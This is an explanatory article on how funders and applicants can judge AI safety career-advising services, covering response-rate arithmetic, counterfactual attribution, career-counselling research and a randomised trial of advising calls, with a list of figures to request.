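The fund could have sent a one-line reply without committing to anything, and that could have changed what Hepburn's donor did. Funders can do better by telling every applicant as soon as money is short. When they reject an application, they could at least give the type of reason, such as cost, results, fit or lack of funds. That takes seconds and avoids the long argument a detailed explanation might start.

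A funder that decides not to renew a service could also offer enough money to close it well. In the example above, two months would cost $60,000. Advisers could then make the introductions they had promised and hold the last check-ins. At a service like Successif, where people are partway through a career change that lasts months, advisers could find each person another adviser.

A service can hand over its work more easily if it prepares while it still has staff. Each mailing list, website and online group should have an owner. When AI Safety Support stopped, Hepburn said the Slack group could continue but would benefit from a new owner. Advisees' records are harder to pass on, because people who told one organisation about their savings or problems with a manager may not want another to have those notes. A service can ask on its application form whether it may transfer the notes if it closes,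 which is much simpler than trying to reach 311 people in the last week.

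## What the published results show

Most people who gave Arkose feedback said its calls had helped them, but funders turned it down. Anyone deciding whether to fund or apply to an advising service will see similar figures. How much those figures prove depends on who answered, how long after the call, and whether they were reporting an opinion, an intention or something they had already done.

### Arkose's 78%

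Arkose reported that 78% of the professionals it spoke to said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That figure covers only the 52% who gave feedback, or about 162 of 311 people. So about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to, reported this effect.

The other 149 people didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of them would have said yes, to nearly 90%, if all of them would have. It is probably a little below 78%, because people who enjoyed a call are more likely to fill in a form about it. For any survey, multiplying the reported share by the response rate gives the lowest possible share, and adding to that the share of people who didn't answer gives the highest.

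By the time Arkose had held 223 calls, 115 people had given feedback. The most common answer, from 42 of them, was that the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety by one to three months. Three others reported a change of direction so large that they couldn't put a number on it. Arkose thought one to three months was a great result for a senior researcher. It would be if the researcher started a safety project three months earlier, but much less so if she read a few papers three months earlier, and "involvement" could mean either.

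Arkose sent the form straight after the call, so people were predicting what they would do, often with little to base a prediction on. Among those who came through cold emails, Arkose judged that 46% had known nothing about AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. These people probably wouldn't have joined the field soon without a push, which makes it more believable that the call made a difference. But they had also learned about the field less than an hour earlier, and may have lost interest by the following week.

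Six months after each call, Arkose asked people what they had done. By the time it had held 223 calls, 12 people had answered. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Reports of what people did are much better evidence than predictions, but 12 answers are too few to estimate a rate. Arkose also asked about its introductions to experts, and 14 people replied. Nine of them had spoken to the expert within six weeks, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable.

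If the calls sped up only the 126 people, Arkose's main grant of $683,000 comes to about $5,400 per person. Several funders told Arkose in its last months that it was close to their bar for funding, so a few dozen more responses to the six-month form might have changed their decisions.

### From satisfaction to placements

Placements are better evidence that advising works than satisfaction or changed plans, because an advisee can be happy with a call and change nothing, or change her plan and never act on it, or act on it only by going to an event. The best evidence is a placement that wouldn't have happened without the service. The stronger measures take longer to collect. A marketing specialist at 80,000 Hours put the average gap between first hearing of the organisation and making an important career change at about two years, so a service that opened last year will mostly have the weaker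 measures.

The table lists the main published figures, from weakest to strongest.

| Figure | Who answered | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours: 95% would recommend it to a friend | Number not published | Not published | Satisfaction |
| 80,000 Hours: usefulness of 5.88 to 6.03 out of 7 | Number not published | Yearly averages, 2020–2024 | Satisfaction |
| Arkose: 78% say the call sped them up | 52% of 311 people | Straight after the call | Expected action |
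| 80,000 Hours: 76% changed to a higher-impact plan | Number not published | Not published | Plan change |
| Probably Good: 190+ people changed plans | Number asked not published | Late 2024 to May 2026 | Plan change, all programmes |
| Probably Good: 380+ people took 1,100+ actions | Number asked not published | Late 2024 to May 2026 | Action, all programmes |
| Arkose: 5 applied for jobs, 3 did new research | 12 people | Six months after the call | Action |
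| Successif: four example job moves | Chosen from 200+ advisees | By July 2025 | Placement, no total |
| Probably Good: 85+ career transitions | Number asked not published | Late 2024 to May 2026 | Placement, all programmes |

80,000 Hours says that of "the thousands of people we've advised", 95% would recommend the service and 76% changed their plans, but these percentages can only describe the people who answered. If the response rate was the same as Arkose's, 49% of all advisees said they would recommend the service and 40% said they had changed their plans.

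Another weakness of satisfaction scores is that they barely change. 80,000 Hours held more than five times as many calls in 2023 as in 2020, and the average usefulness rating was 5.91 in both years. Perhaps the team kept its quality steady as it grew, or perhaps most people give about six out of seven to a free conversation with someone friendly and well informed. Users give the AI adviser 6.0, though they are answering a different question. A rating like this is mainly useful for detecting problems, because a fall to 5 would mean that something had gone wrong. 80,000 Hours also warns that the review with these ratings is more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because it was short and challenges are harder to write about clearly.

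*We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (80,000 Hours, 2015) reports that 85 of 217 survey respondents said they had significantly changed their plans because of the organisation. Staff had already counted 13 of them the year before. They rejected 18 of the other 72, or a quarter, mostly because the person gave only a vague answer or described an intention to change in the future. The 54 claims they accepted were still only about plans.

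80,000 Hours (2014) called changed behaviour more important than changed plans, and asked people whether they had followed through. More than a third of the people who had changed plans in that analysis intended to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job in order to donate. 80,000 Hours had presented the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example of this path, and publicly regretted it after his company FTX collapsed. A service counts a plan as improved when it moves towards the service's own advice, so the value of a plan change depends on how good that advice was.

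Counts of actions mix large and small steps. Probably Good reports 1,100 actions, about three per person, including volunteering, donating, going to events and learning new skills. A funder can't tell from the total whether anyone came closer to a job.

Probably Good counted 85 transitions, about 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five then. The new total includes people helped by its job board, newsletter, workshops and headhunting as well as its advising. One reader said that FarmKind's first hire had found FarmKind through Probably Good, and such a person may never have spoken to an adviser. If all 85 people had come through the 500 or so calls, the rate would be 17 placements per 100 calls. The true rate so far must be lower, although some recent advisees will move later. Probably Good also works across many causes, and it hasn't said how many of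 the 85 went into AI safety.

Successif hasn't published the number of advisees who found jobs. It writes in *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* that it has seen practices that supported "a majority of advisees in their transition success", but it doesn't define success. Besides the school principal and the digital designer, its examples are an engineer who was offered a communications job and a consultant who became a research manager. Four moves among more than 200 advisees would be under 2%, but Successif presumably knows of many more, so it is worth asking for the total.

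Placement counts can also be too low, because people who find jobs often don't tell the service. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found jobs or other openings through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organization had increased their impact. Of these, 266 had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without it. Staff then read the answers and judged 19 cases most impressive and 69 moderately impressive.

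A 30% threshold includes people who thought they would probably have made the move anyway. If ten people each saw exactly a 30% chance that they would not have moved otherwise, the expected number of extra moves is three. Respondents most often named the website as the main cause, so only some of the 266 changes can be attributed to advising.

The figure of 266 out of 1,021 is not a success rate either. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey through its newsletter, podcast and paid adverts, and emailed everyone it had advised and some applicants it had rejected. It also wrote to people whose new jobs staff had already celebrated in an internal chat channel, and team leaders personally messaged people their programmes had helped. This is a sensible way to find success stories, but it makes them over-represented in the sample.

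Probably Good asks people how likely they were to change careers without its help, then considers their comments and which of its services they used. It calls the method a work in progress and doesn't say whether the 85 transitions are the total before or after this adjustment.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a charity that offers courses and advising to people who want to work for animals, tried to give partial credit for job placements. Its unit is roughly the value of a top candidate who would not otherwise have been available taking an average job at an animal charity. Staff interview people who found such a job after taking its online course, and estimate how much of a unit each case is worth. The charity credited the course with five units by late 2022. Readers can add up or compare these units more safely than raw placements, but each estimate rests on a judgement that outsiders can't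 check.

80,000 Hours had similar trouble with its detailed case studies. The staff member who ran its impact evaluation until late 2022 considered them the closest it had come to a single good measure, but listed several problems. The results arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to produce. Two people could score the same case differently, as could one person on different days. The case studies also missed most of the organisation's impact, and it couldn't publish them.

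Asking the advisee can mislead in several ways:

- **Selection.** Services choose promising people, some of whom would have found a job in the field without a call.
- **Memory.** A year after a career change, few people can reconstruct what they would otherwise have done. The move now looks natural, and the call is easy to remember because it happened on a particular day. Ten small conversations with colleagues may have mattered more.
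- **Politeness.** In the case studies at 80,000 Hours, staff put the questions to people directly. It's hard to tell someone who gave you free help that it made no difference, especially if she may introduce you to an employer next year.
- **Shared credit.** In the 2022 survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation, had also influenced their career plans. Marais, the web designer who had calls with both Probably Good and AI Safety Quest, could appear in the results of both services if she finds a permanent job.

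Two organisations can each truthfully say that someone wouldn't have her job without them. For example, she may have needed an introductory course to learn about the field and an advising call to learn about the vacancy. A donor who funds both organisations and adds up their results will count that job twice.

Checking with employers is more reliable, so 80,000 Hours can say more about its headhunting placements than about its advising calls, where there is no employer to ask. Its yearly survey gets more than 1,000 answers, so it follows only the people whose careers it seems to have affected most for several years. This saves a lot of work, but the later success of its best cases is weak evidence about the average advisee.

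### What research on career counselling adds

Researchers have studied ordinary career counselling for decades, often with control groups that got no help. *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, which averages findings across many studies and gives larger studies more weight. According to *Meta reviews* (2025), a list of research kept by Britain's Career Development Institute, it covered 57 studies and seven outcomes. The outcomes included how decided people were about a career and what barriers they saw, but not whether they got a job. The largest effect was on people's confidence that they could make career decisions.

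Studies in this field usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much scores typically vary from person to person. In the 2026 trial *Effects of a future work self writing intervention on ruminative career exploration*, researchers randomly assigned final-year university students to write about their future working selves, do another activity, or wait. The writers became more ready to make a decision than the waiting group, with an effect size of 0.43, which puts the average writer ahead of about two-thirds of the people who waited. The effect on difficulties with inconsistent information was 0.35, and the effect on lack of information was 0.11, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with the students who did another activity, the effects were slightly smaller, at 0.38, 0.30 and 0.09.

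This fits with 80,000 Hours' advisees valuing its preparation document. Writing seems to help people prepare to choose, but an adviser has to tell them which organisations are hiring and what a policy job involves.

In 2000, the American psychologists Brown and Ryan Krane identified five components that make career counselling work. *Evidence Based Practice in Career and Workforce Development Interventions* (2017) lists them as written exercises, individual interpretation and feedback, information about the world of work, models to learn from, and building support among the people around the client. The services described here offer versions of most of these through the preparation document, the call, the adviser's knowledge of employers, and introductions to people who have made a similar move. The services give the least attention to support from family and friends, and a half-hour call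 leaves little time for it.

Whiston and colleagues retested these ideas and found that three other ingredients had a greater effect: support from the counsellor, clarifying the client's values, and explaining how people make and carry out decisions. *What is best practice in careers education?* notes that the two lists are hard to compare because Brown and Ryan Krane didn't report an effect size for each ingredient. An adviser would be unwise to redesign her calls around either list, but both give her reason to spend time on feedback and values as well as vacancies.

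The evidence on format is less settled. *Career construction theory*, a review of one school of career counselling, describes a meta-analysis in which career courses worked best overall but individual counselling achieved more per session. In a later meta-analysis, individual counselling worked best and computer systems were the most cost-effective. Brown and Ryan Krane concluded that four or five sessions are effective for many clients. Most AI safety services offer one call, so their results could easily be weaker than the research average. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) combines 14 studies, with 1,721 participants, of online counselling, a format closer to a video call. But some of the studies had no proper control group, and all the outcomes were psychological.

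There is much less research on jobs. A 2003 review for the OECD, on the Career Development Institute's list, found that studies tended to show changes in attitudes more than in employment or education. A 2016 review on the same list looked at economic outcomes and found positive results in roughly six or seven of every ten studies, with the rest mixed or inconclusive. Knowledge Centre for Education (2026), a Norwegian research group, mapped outcome studies published since 2014 but didn't estimate effects, partly because it aimed to find out where there was enough research to do so. *A systematic review on career interventions for high school students* found few studies that followed up with students later, and reported that the benefits didn't last well.

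The general research therefore makes it likely that a good call leaves someone clearer and more confident, but gives much less support for the idea that they will end up in a different job. Much of it also concerns students choosing among ordinary occupations, whereas someone seeking advice on AI safety may be a 45-year-old lawyer trying to enter a field of a few thousand people. Confidence could help such a person more than it helps students, since Successif's advisees often underrate themselves, but it could also do little if hundreds of confident people are applying for each post.

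### The closest trial

Animal Advocacy Careers has tested calls very similar to those at 80,000 Hours. It randomly invited 68 of 134 applicants to a one-hour call and told the rest that it couldn't help them. Sixty-two calls took place. Six months after applying, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done, and how much good they expected to do.

The invited group was more likely than the comparison group, by roughly ten percentage points, to have taken a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals. The gaps were similar for having several serious conversations about their careers and for changing how much they gave or volunteered. The invited group also expected to do somewhat more good. Attitudes hardly changed, and the difference in career plans was too small to rule out chance. The charity said it had predicted better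 results.

More people in the control group than in the invited group failed to answer the later survey. This would make the control group look better than it was if the least successful people dropped out, or worse if the most successful did, and nobody knows which happened. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids the problem of missing answers, and thought the results promising.

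The charity later reported that 100 calls in 2024 had led to eight career changes that it knew of so far. This is close to the trial's one in ten, but the count had no control group. Together, the figures suggest that around one call in ten might lead to a new role within a year. This is a very rough guide for AI safety, because the jobs, applicants and competition are different, and the trial was small enough that the true effect could be zero.

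80,000 Hours could run a better trial. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of people who start a new role, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. The charity turns away thousands of applicants a year, so it could hold a lottery among 400 it is unsure whether to accept and invite half of them. The 200 calls would take up about 15% of a year's total. A commenter on the charity's study suggested paying people well to answer the final survey and having someone who doesn't know who got a call rate their LinkedIn profiles. Both measures would address the weakness that spoiled the first trial.

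### Figures to ask for

A funder can ask a service for these figures, and a service can collect most of them from its first month:

- how many people had a call in a given year, and how many of them the service has tried to contact since
- how many answered, and how long after the call
- how many started a new job, fellowship or course within two years, including people who didn't answer but whose LinkedIn profile shows a move
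- how many of those moves were into AI safety, and how many followed a call rather than another of the service's programmes
- what each of those people said they would have done otherwise, and whether their own adviser was the one asking
- which other services they used
- how many people found the call useless or harmful (Arkose offered to share such cases on request)
- the full cost of the programme for the same year, including the cost of finding applicants

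An advisee has less time and needs to know only how many of the people the service advised two years ago, among those with a background like hers, now do the work she wants to do.
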